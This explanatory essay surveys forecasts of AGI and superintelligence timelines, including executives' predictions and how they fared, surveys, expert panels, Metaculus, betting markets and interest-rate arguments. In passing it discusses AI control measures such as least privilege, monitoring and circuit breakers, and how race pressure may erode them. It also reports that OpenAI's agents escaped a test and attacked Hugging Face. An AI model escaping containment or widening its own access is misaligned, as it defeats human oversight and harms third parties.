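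Patel's dates have also shifted less than it seems. In June 2025 he already gave even odds of humanlike learning by 2032, expected at least "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion" to follow, and called misaligned superintelligence in 2028 a plausible outcome. He now expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, which is top-expert-dominating AI, a step short of superintelligence.

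None of the predictions with a date has fallen due.

| Who and when | Prediction | Falls due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2026 | Training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence | No date | Untested |
| LeCun, January 2026 | Agents must be able to predict the consequences of their actions | No date | Agents do well in code and mathematics; robots lag |
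| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that really work are about a decade away | About 2035 | Too slow for code and mathematics; open elsewhere |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns a white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | Not yet |
| Patel, December 2025 | Automated researchers without humanlike learning will not work out AGI | No date | Untested; Patel has dropped it |

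### Ability is not power

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), uses "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. Its argument does not depend on AI lacking any particular ability. It separates the invention of methods, the development of applications that use them, and the adoption of those applications. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Each step has its own pace, so rapid progress in models need not mean rapid change in law firms.

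The slowest part of adopting a technology comes after people have started using it, when organisations rebuild themselves around it. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published from a keynote he gave in Seoul in July 2026, uses the example of factory electrification. In the old factories, one large steam engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work. The benefits came when they realised they could take power wherever they needed it, and laid out the whole factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks firms that want AI as a "drop-in replacement" for employees are repeating the owners' mistake. He said the rebuilding had not really started even in software engineering, where people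 took up AI early.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list other obstacles that arise earlier in the process: the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, safety, laws and norms. They also cite self-driving cars, which took decades, as a case of learning by doing. A car has to encounter rare situations on real roads to learn from them, but nobody should let it onto those roads until it is fairly safe, so use and improvement have to grow together.

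Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about control by proposing to divide intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), roughly what a system can do and how much it can change the world around it. A brilliant strategist in a prison cell, for example, has plenty of capability but little power. They think talk of superintelligence blurs the two, and they call the concept "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

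More capable AI doesn't automatically gain power, so people can decide how much to give it. *AI as Normal Technology* describes controls such as auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", or giving a system only the access its task requires. An AI that handles invoices, for example, might be allowed to read them and propose payments but not to move money. The paper predicts that supervising and restricting AI will make up a growing share of people's work.

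Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that an AI cannot escape such limits just by improving its own design. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it, which combines a forecast with a hope. A company losing a race has a reason to widen its AI's permissions, because asking for approval takes time, and the external limit then holds only as long as the company is willing to wait.

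AI could also help install itself, which electricity could not. An AI that outperforms the best consultants could plan the new factory, write its software and train its staff, so the 40 years that electrification took may be a poor guide. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. Even so, his estimate leaves a 50% chance that the change takes ten years or more, which concedes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

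A more damaging reply is that recursive self-improvement needs very few adopters. The AI labs build their own tools and are keener than anyone to use them, and slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, doesn't delay them. AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them while most offices were still working out how to use the products of 2026.

Narayanan has softened his position on a fast takeoff. In 2025 he and Kapoor rejected the idea, but in the Seoul keynote he said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

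In September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI now leads. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and that even a fully automated process need not produce faster progress. He expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps humans involved at enough points to stay in charge. He wrote that full recursive self-improvement could break that balance.

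So his confidence now depends on people staying in the loop, but the near camp predicts that they won't. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in an August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But Narayanan does not rely on this when arguing against an intelligence explosion, because the agents might soon overcome their limitations.

The two men's core claim is also hard to disprove. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when labs develop it. They call this a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost a tautology, and superintelligence could arrive at any date without refuting it. Their bolder forecast, that AI's effects will take decades to arrive, would fail if AI took over most office work within a few years of becoming able to do it.

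### A faulty concept

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in a 2025 paper that AGI is a myth that distorts policy. He traces the myth to three fallacies: that machine intelligence can be general without limit, that machines will have human motives, and that enough intelligence confers unlimited physical power. The case that superintelligence is near is weak if it depends on any of these, however well AI systems score on benchmarks.

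The case that superintelligence is near holds that automated AI research will lead to systems that far exceed people at virtually every cognitive task. Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many who accept this argument also believe those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

This argument doesn't require unlimited generality. AI research is one field, and "virtually every cognitive task" is a long but finite list. The weak point is the step from one to the other, because it isn't obvious that a machine that excels at AI research could build one that excels at law. Patel answers that learning methods carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also works for generating images. They debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and people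 now use them for much else. This is a decent argument from experience, but it could fail for skills where nobody can reliably mark the answers.

The charge about motives has no bearing on the dates. Whether AI can do a task by 2028 depends on its ability, and a chess program can defend its king without fearing death. Motives matter to the argument that superintelligence would escape human control, but even that argument requires only a system that persistently pursues some goal, which need not be a human one. Mueller's warning does apply to loose talk, including the reassuring kind. When Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, one point at issue was how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice, a description that also attributes a human trait to them.

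Mueller's argument about physical power is stronger. The claims about research and ability can be true without such power, because AI research and desk work happen mostly on computers, but the claim about transformation depends on it. In one version that Williams cites, a century of technological progress happens in a decade. That would require laboratories, factories and licensing offices to move far faster than they ever have, though not unlimited power. Someone could reasonably expect superintelligence in 2029 and still think that new drugs will need years of trials.

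Mueller may well be right that "AGI" is too vague to be useful. But that would make "no AGI before 2050" as empty as "AGI by 2028", so his argument doesn't support a late date. Forecasters can also avoid this problem by predicting something observable, as Patel did with his taxes.

### What the two camps disagree about

The distance between the camps is sometimes modest. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, puts the chance at around 20%. According to Patel they agreed that the difference isn't huge, and that either figure is high enough to call for a plan. They differ in how they expect the world to behave, and evidence can settle at least part of that:

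1. Whether past claims about AI have held up. The record may differ between ability and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.
2. Whether AI research is accelerating, and whether the acceleration can feed itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, as Dean Ball reports in *Iron Makes Iron*. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Both could be right, since one speed-up need not bring about another.
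3. Whether ability turns quickly into use. Benchmark scores can't answer this. It would take figures on employment, on what firms actually buy, and on how many decisions they let AI make without anyone checking.

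## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

Predictions about AI have long had a poor reputation. Müller and Bostrom warned in their survey that such predictions are often inaccurate, citing a study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague of older ones. They added that the expected date tends to be about 25 years away whenever people are asked, so many forecasters will have retired before their predictions can be checked. Müller and Bostrom also cited a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in about 1972 among 67 British and American computer scientists. 17% expected computers to match adult human intelligence in 20 years, which was badly wrong, while 25% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

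Executives now give dates a year or two ahead, so other people can check them. Of the prominent predictions tracked in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those had come true. jessicata, who compiles AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. Neither list is a fair sample because, as jessicata acknowledges, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

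Some of the predictions below were wrong. Others came true after their deadline, and a few are too vague to judge.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Wrong about jobs, arguable about ability |
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
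| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | About a year late at Anthropic, still false for the industry |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Right, and too cautious |
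| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence, by "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | Probably late |

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant software in general, he was wrong. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged the prediction nowhere near coming true.

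A month later, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the prediction had failed even on the most charitable reading, that it covered only Anthropic. AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that are run once and thrown away. But Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

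According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company reported that Claude's share of code contributions was more than 90% in September 2026. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or show how much of the code went into use without human changes. Still, it is reasonable to say that Amodei's prediction came true at his own company about a year late.

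The prediction has not come true elsewhere. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). A survey of programmers by the software company JetBrains put the share at 47% for 2026, according to Cross (2026) in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, and companies count different things. Thubron lists a dozen of their figures in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. The figure for the financial company Chime jumped from 29% to 84% in four months, but Chime was counting code that AI had merely helped with.

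The blog Daring Fireball saved Amodei's prediction, planning to mock it a year later. When the anniversary came, the blog's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded only that he "wasn't exactly right" and that his remarks had been too facile. That seems fair, because the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity, which is what people wanted to know about. Suppose a team writes 100 useful lines a day by hand, then has an AI write another 900 lines of charts and experiments that the team could have done without. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the team is hardly more productive. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

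Amodei was talking about jobs, and he said programmers would still be needed to decide what a program should do and how to design it. That part of his prediction has been right so far. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

When a prediction misses its deadline, the length of the delay matters. Amodei's prediction took about 18 months to come true, when he had allowed six at most. If Altman's two-year estimate for early superintelligence is off by the same factor, it would arrive in 2032. But one case can't establish such a factor, and some delays have been shorter. In 2024 Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong about the year and the model, but OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026, so the missed deadline didn't mean that the result was far off.

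### Radiologists, geniuses and agents

In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. This is probably the most famous failed prediction in AI. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. That is a fair judgment of his advice, since a medical student who followed it would have avoided a profession that badly needed people.

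But Hinton's prediction was about ability, and the number of radiologists can't test that. A program could read scans better than any radiologist while hospitals hired more radiologists than ever, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton's mistake was to infer what would happen to the job from what a machine could do. The executives make the same mistake in several of their statements about white-collar work.

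Musk's prediction for 2025 was wrong on any ordinary reading, because no AI that year could do everything a clever person could. jessicata marked it only "mostly false" because AI's abilities are so uneven. During 2025 Musk also predicted that digital superintelligence might come that year and would otherwise come the next year "for sure", which gives him until the end of this month. He defined it as being "smarter than any human at anything". Taken literally, this could mean smarter at something, as chess programs already are, but he presumably meant everything. AI does not yet meet that standard, since it cannot replace Dwarkesh Patel's video editor.

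Altman's prediction is harder to grade because he said only that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed, but programmers were using agents by then, so a generous judge could call it a hit. A study by Anthropic found that agents were widely used in software development and barely used anywhere else, according to The Decoder. Altman never said how many agents would count as joining the workforce.

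Some recent statements cannot be graded. In August 2026, Altman estimated that OpenAI would declare by December that it had achieved AGI internally, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). This prediction has a date, but Altman will also decide whether it has come true, and outsiders can't examine the system.

### Predictions that fall due this winter

OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was much too modest. Altman had said in mid-2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights, and AI has since contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that, at a preview of OpenAI's Astra model, Altman called it the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser correctly predicted that models would be able to work for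 a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026.

OpenAI had also aimed to build an AI research assistant as good as an intern by September 2026, and by March 2028 an AI researcher that works entirely by itself, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. In August Pachocki announced that Astra was the intern-level assistant. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki lowered the goal for 2028, forecasting that AI would do a "significant fraction" of the research. Reaching that in 2028 would not fulfil the original prediction.

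At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code. By August, the agents that each employee directed were working six times as many hours as the employee, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and junior people's share of technical hires had dropped from 27% to 9%. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human instructions, decisions or approval. So AI may well do most of the work at Anthropic, measured by hours, but it does not yet do the job from start to finish, even though the company has a strong incentive to automate it.

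The most important prediction soon to be tested is Anthropic's. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that it could come as early as 2026. He describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and able to work alone for weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025, proposes counting the prediction as wrong if AI obviously can't automate AI research by the start of July 2027. It gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

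To allow an earlier check, the essay worked backwards from March 2027 to what AI would have to do along the way:

- By March 2026, succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer a day.
- By September 2026, do the same for tasks that take many months.
- By December 2026, do virtually all research engineering.

The first of these was close. In the spring of 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Redwood Research halves METR's figures to allow for the messier tasks inside a company, which leaves about eight hours, or a working day. The essay had also projected METR's trend forward, and its projection reached 16 hours only at the end of 2026. So in the spring AI was more than half a year ahead of the sceptic's projection and roughly on Anthropic's schedule.

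But that schedule then speeds up sharply. It gave AI six months to go from tasks that take a day to tasks that take many months, and AI doesn't seem to have managed it. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is much more than most people expected in 2025, but far from all of the work. The predicted events will probably come late, though 6% now looks too low for what was a real possibility in the spring.

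### Keeping score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's average score can range from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 1, for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong.

Suppose that someone had been 90% sure of each of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger. One came true, for a score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The other four score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each. The average is

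(0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.65.

A person who knew nothing about AI and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.16. Under this formula, confident predictions score worse than cautious ones when they are wrong and better when they are right.

Executives' predictions are hard to score this way because they seldom give a number. If Altman's "may" meant 30%, his penalty for agents failing to arrive in 2025 would be only 0.09. If it meant 90%, the penalty would be 0.81. Listeners tend to assume the higher figure, and he can later point to the lower one. For Amodei's prediction about code, Redwood Research tried to infer the missing number, reasoning that a range of three to six months implies about a 65% chance by the sixth month. That would give Amodei a penalty of 0.42, which is poor but not terrible.

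Amodei deserves some credit for once giving a probability himself. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or perhaps four years. His forecast will get a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.09 if he is right, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if he is wrong. The last of his dates is March 2029, and before anyone can score the forecast, people will have to agree on what counts as a model as intelligent as a Nobel Prize winner.

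### The cautious side

People who expected little from AI have also been wrong. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people and rewarded accurate forecasts, as it explains in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for high-school students.

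AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025 and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores on this question are about 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.81 someone would get for being 90% sure of something that didn't happen.

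The tournament also covered three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. They underestimated AI without being pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, when it actually cost $7.50.

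Even enthusiasts used to underestimate AI progress. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose participants gave even odds that a machine would pass an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and do Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2023, jessicata predicted that AI would still fail at simple word puzzles in 2025, such as writing a sequence of 20 words with particular repetitions. She later said she was wrong and had underestimated the progress of language models.

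Some sceptics were right, however. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025, and none did. One of the tasks was writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, which a reader replying to jessicata said Anthropic's latest model could probably already do.

The tournament gives little support for trusting someone's views on superintelligence just because they foresaw the gold medal. Participants who did well on the 38 questions settled so far held much the same range of views about risks to humanity by 2100 as those who did badly. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. A good record of forecasting three years ahead shows that someone can read a trend, but superintelligence by 2028 depends on whether that trend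 holds, speeds up or slows down.

### What financial interest explains

Most of the executives' failed predictions gave dates that were too early, as one would expect if the executives were exaggerating for investors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some people dismissed even this as a marketing stunt.

Self-interest doesn't explain the record very well. Predicting AI is difficult, and honest people also get it wrong. OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries was too low, which didn't help it sell shares. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AGI, by his definition, would exist by the end of 2025, even though he stood to lose money if that date was too early. The superforecasters stood to gain from being accurate, but their forecasts missed by more than most executives' did,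 in the opposite direction.

Some of the executives' caution has also cost them money. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months in 2022 because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. In an interview published by The Singju Post, Amodei explained that the US government later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some uses of its models, and that Anthropic lost government work as a result. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that progress on safety would probably set the pace of OpenAI's releases from now on.

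These examples show that the executives don't always put sales first, but they are weaker evidence about when the technology will arrive. A company can give up revenue because it sincerely believes its technology is dangerous and still be wrong about the timing. Caution can also be profitable in the long run, if it earns the trust of customers and regulators. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are the least impressive, because companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the prospectus says that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk. It also presents this use of AI as a reason to expect faster growth.

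Financial interest better explains what executives say after a deadline has passed. Amodei called his prediction about code "absolutely true" when it was at best half true. In a later interview, transcribed in blog-e4l's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With that margin, almost any missed forecast of three to six months would count as a success. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has published the changes to its forecast dates and the reasons for them.

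Some kinds of statement therefore deserve more trust than others. Redwood Research distrusts Amodei's offhand remarks but believes the specific figures in Anthropic's technical reports, which more people check for mistakes. A prospectus deserves some of the same trust because investors can sue if it is false. However, Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that nobody outside the company has verified several of the figures. Redwood worries more that Anthropic will not admit it if powerful AI fails to appear on time. On the test Redwood proposed, that should be clear by July 2027.

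## What surveys, forecasting platforms and markets expect

Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites combine many people's predictions about AGI, which avoids relying on any single executive or sceptic and lets some individual mistakes cancel out. Their central dates range from 2027 to 2116. Much of that range comes from differences in who answers and what exactly they are asked to predict. Hardly any of the questions are about superintelligence.

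Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed these methods for the think tank RAND. They found that predicted dates have moved earlier across surveys, platforms and mathematical models, but that nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI because AGI hasn't arrived. Language models drafted most of the text, and the people checking it missed at least one error. A passage on the largest survey uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, although the survey used a much stricter one.

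### Surveys of researchers

That survey dates from 2023, so it is already old. The research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year before.

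AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The average forecast reached 50% only in 2116, although this should nearly coincide with every task being automatable. *AI Impacts Survey*, by thezvi, notes that the survey team was confused by the gap too. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something small, such as translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a priest. Some may also have answered according to what society would accept rather than what is feasible. Whatever the cause, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date far more than a year of news did. The date for tasks moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that time.

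News reports usually quote 2047, the earlier of the dates produced by two survey questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both questions and finds that the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In 2023 the answer had been 27 years, or about 2050, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. The researchers' forecast had therefore moved slightly later less than two years before OpenAI's agents solved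 such a problem. Publishing papers about AI evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting its progress. But mathematics may be the field where AI has surprised people most, so we shouldn't assume that the researchers' other forecasts are also 28 years too late.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods rather than dates. In its March 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure, which sceptics often cite, is compatible with AGI arriving soon, since a respondent could expect a new method to produce it. The prediction is also hard to refute. If AGI came in 2028, a respondent who had answered "unlikely" could point to any training method introduced since 2025 and say that scaling alone had not been enough.

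### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its AGI forecasts come from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human.

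The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 according to the superforecasters. It is easy to misread this as even odds by 2050. The experts' date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the 20% chance that it doesn't has to come off:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance (× 0.8) |
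|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Overall, even odds come in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

A panelist also has to predict what the other panelists will say, which caused a problem in an earlier wave. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the two are different. Suppose a panelist is 60% sure that progress will be slow, and thinks everyone will recognise it if it is. Their best guess for the share choosing "slow" is 100%, not 60%. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability. But the answer still depends on how readily the panel would admit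 that AGI had arrived, and because the question says "every occupation", a reluctant panelist could find many reasons to say it had not.

The panel's forecasts of AI's importance have risen. The institute rates technological importance on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI's level in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. They gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so some of them seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

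These forecasts are now out of date. The panel expected AI to manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The famous proofs and METR's report on Anthropic came later. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* says that after reading that report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would dominate top experts before 2028. Their standard is fairly similar to LEAP's, but their dates are decades earlier.

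### Metaculus and the betting markets

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. Its main AGI question asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. In the summer or early autumn of 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030. The middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

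The median was about 2070 in 2020, according to Sarma and colleagues, so it has moved about 40 years earlier in six years, though not steadily. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030. The median slipped to about 2033 by early 2026, then came back to November 2030 by mid-2026. Despite AI's progress in between, that was seven months later than in early 2025.

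Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its median forecast moved from December 2026 in late 2024 to September 2027 by mid-2026. A system that solves Millennium Prize problems does not yet count because it must also meet specific criteria written in 2020. It must explore an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, after a limited amount of play, and pass a Turing test modelled on a contest that no longer takes place. Labs have little reason to attempt either, so the forecast depends partly on when somebody will run these tests.

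Only one of these Metaculus questions concerns superintelligence. Forecasters estimated how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent system would appear. The median of 357 forecasters was 28 months, and the middle half ranged from eight months to almost ten years. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 75% within 30 years. The Metaculus forecasters expect a far quicker transition, even though weak AGI is a lower level of ability than high-level machine intelligence.

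Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, so taken literally, the forecasts put superintelligence ten months before the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up, and fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. Still, quoting one Metaculus date without the others can make the site's users look more certain and more consistent than they are.

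Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to ask about something it can verify, and that narrow targets are usually easier to hit than AGI in the broad sense. This makes the forecast dates earlier. Traders in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, put the chance that the main question is too weak at 76%, but so few people took part that the figure is weak evidence.

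Real-money markets have a worse version of this problem. Kalshi has listed a contract that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Altman has said he expects such an announcement this year, so a trader in that contract is mostly betting on a company's choice of words. Long contracts also tie up traders' money, which lowers the price they will pay. If an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2036, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in 2036 if the event happens is worth 34 cents today. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, readers who treat the price as a probability will see a 34% chance instead of 50%.

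In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an excellent record on world events, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The forecast was bold at the time, but it is almost four years old and came before GPT-4.

### What interest rates suggest

Bond investors have far more money at stake than anyone on Kalshi. In 2023 Trevor Chow and the economists Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (the rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have even less reason to save. Both a boom and a catastrophe should therefore push rates up. A standard formula puts it this way:

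*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

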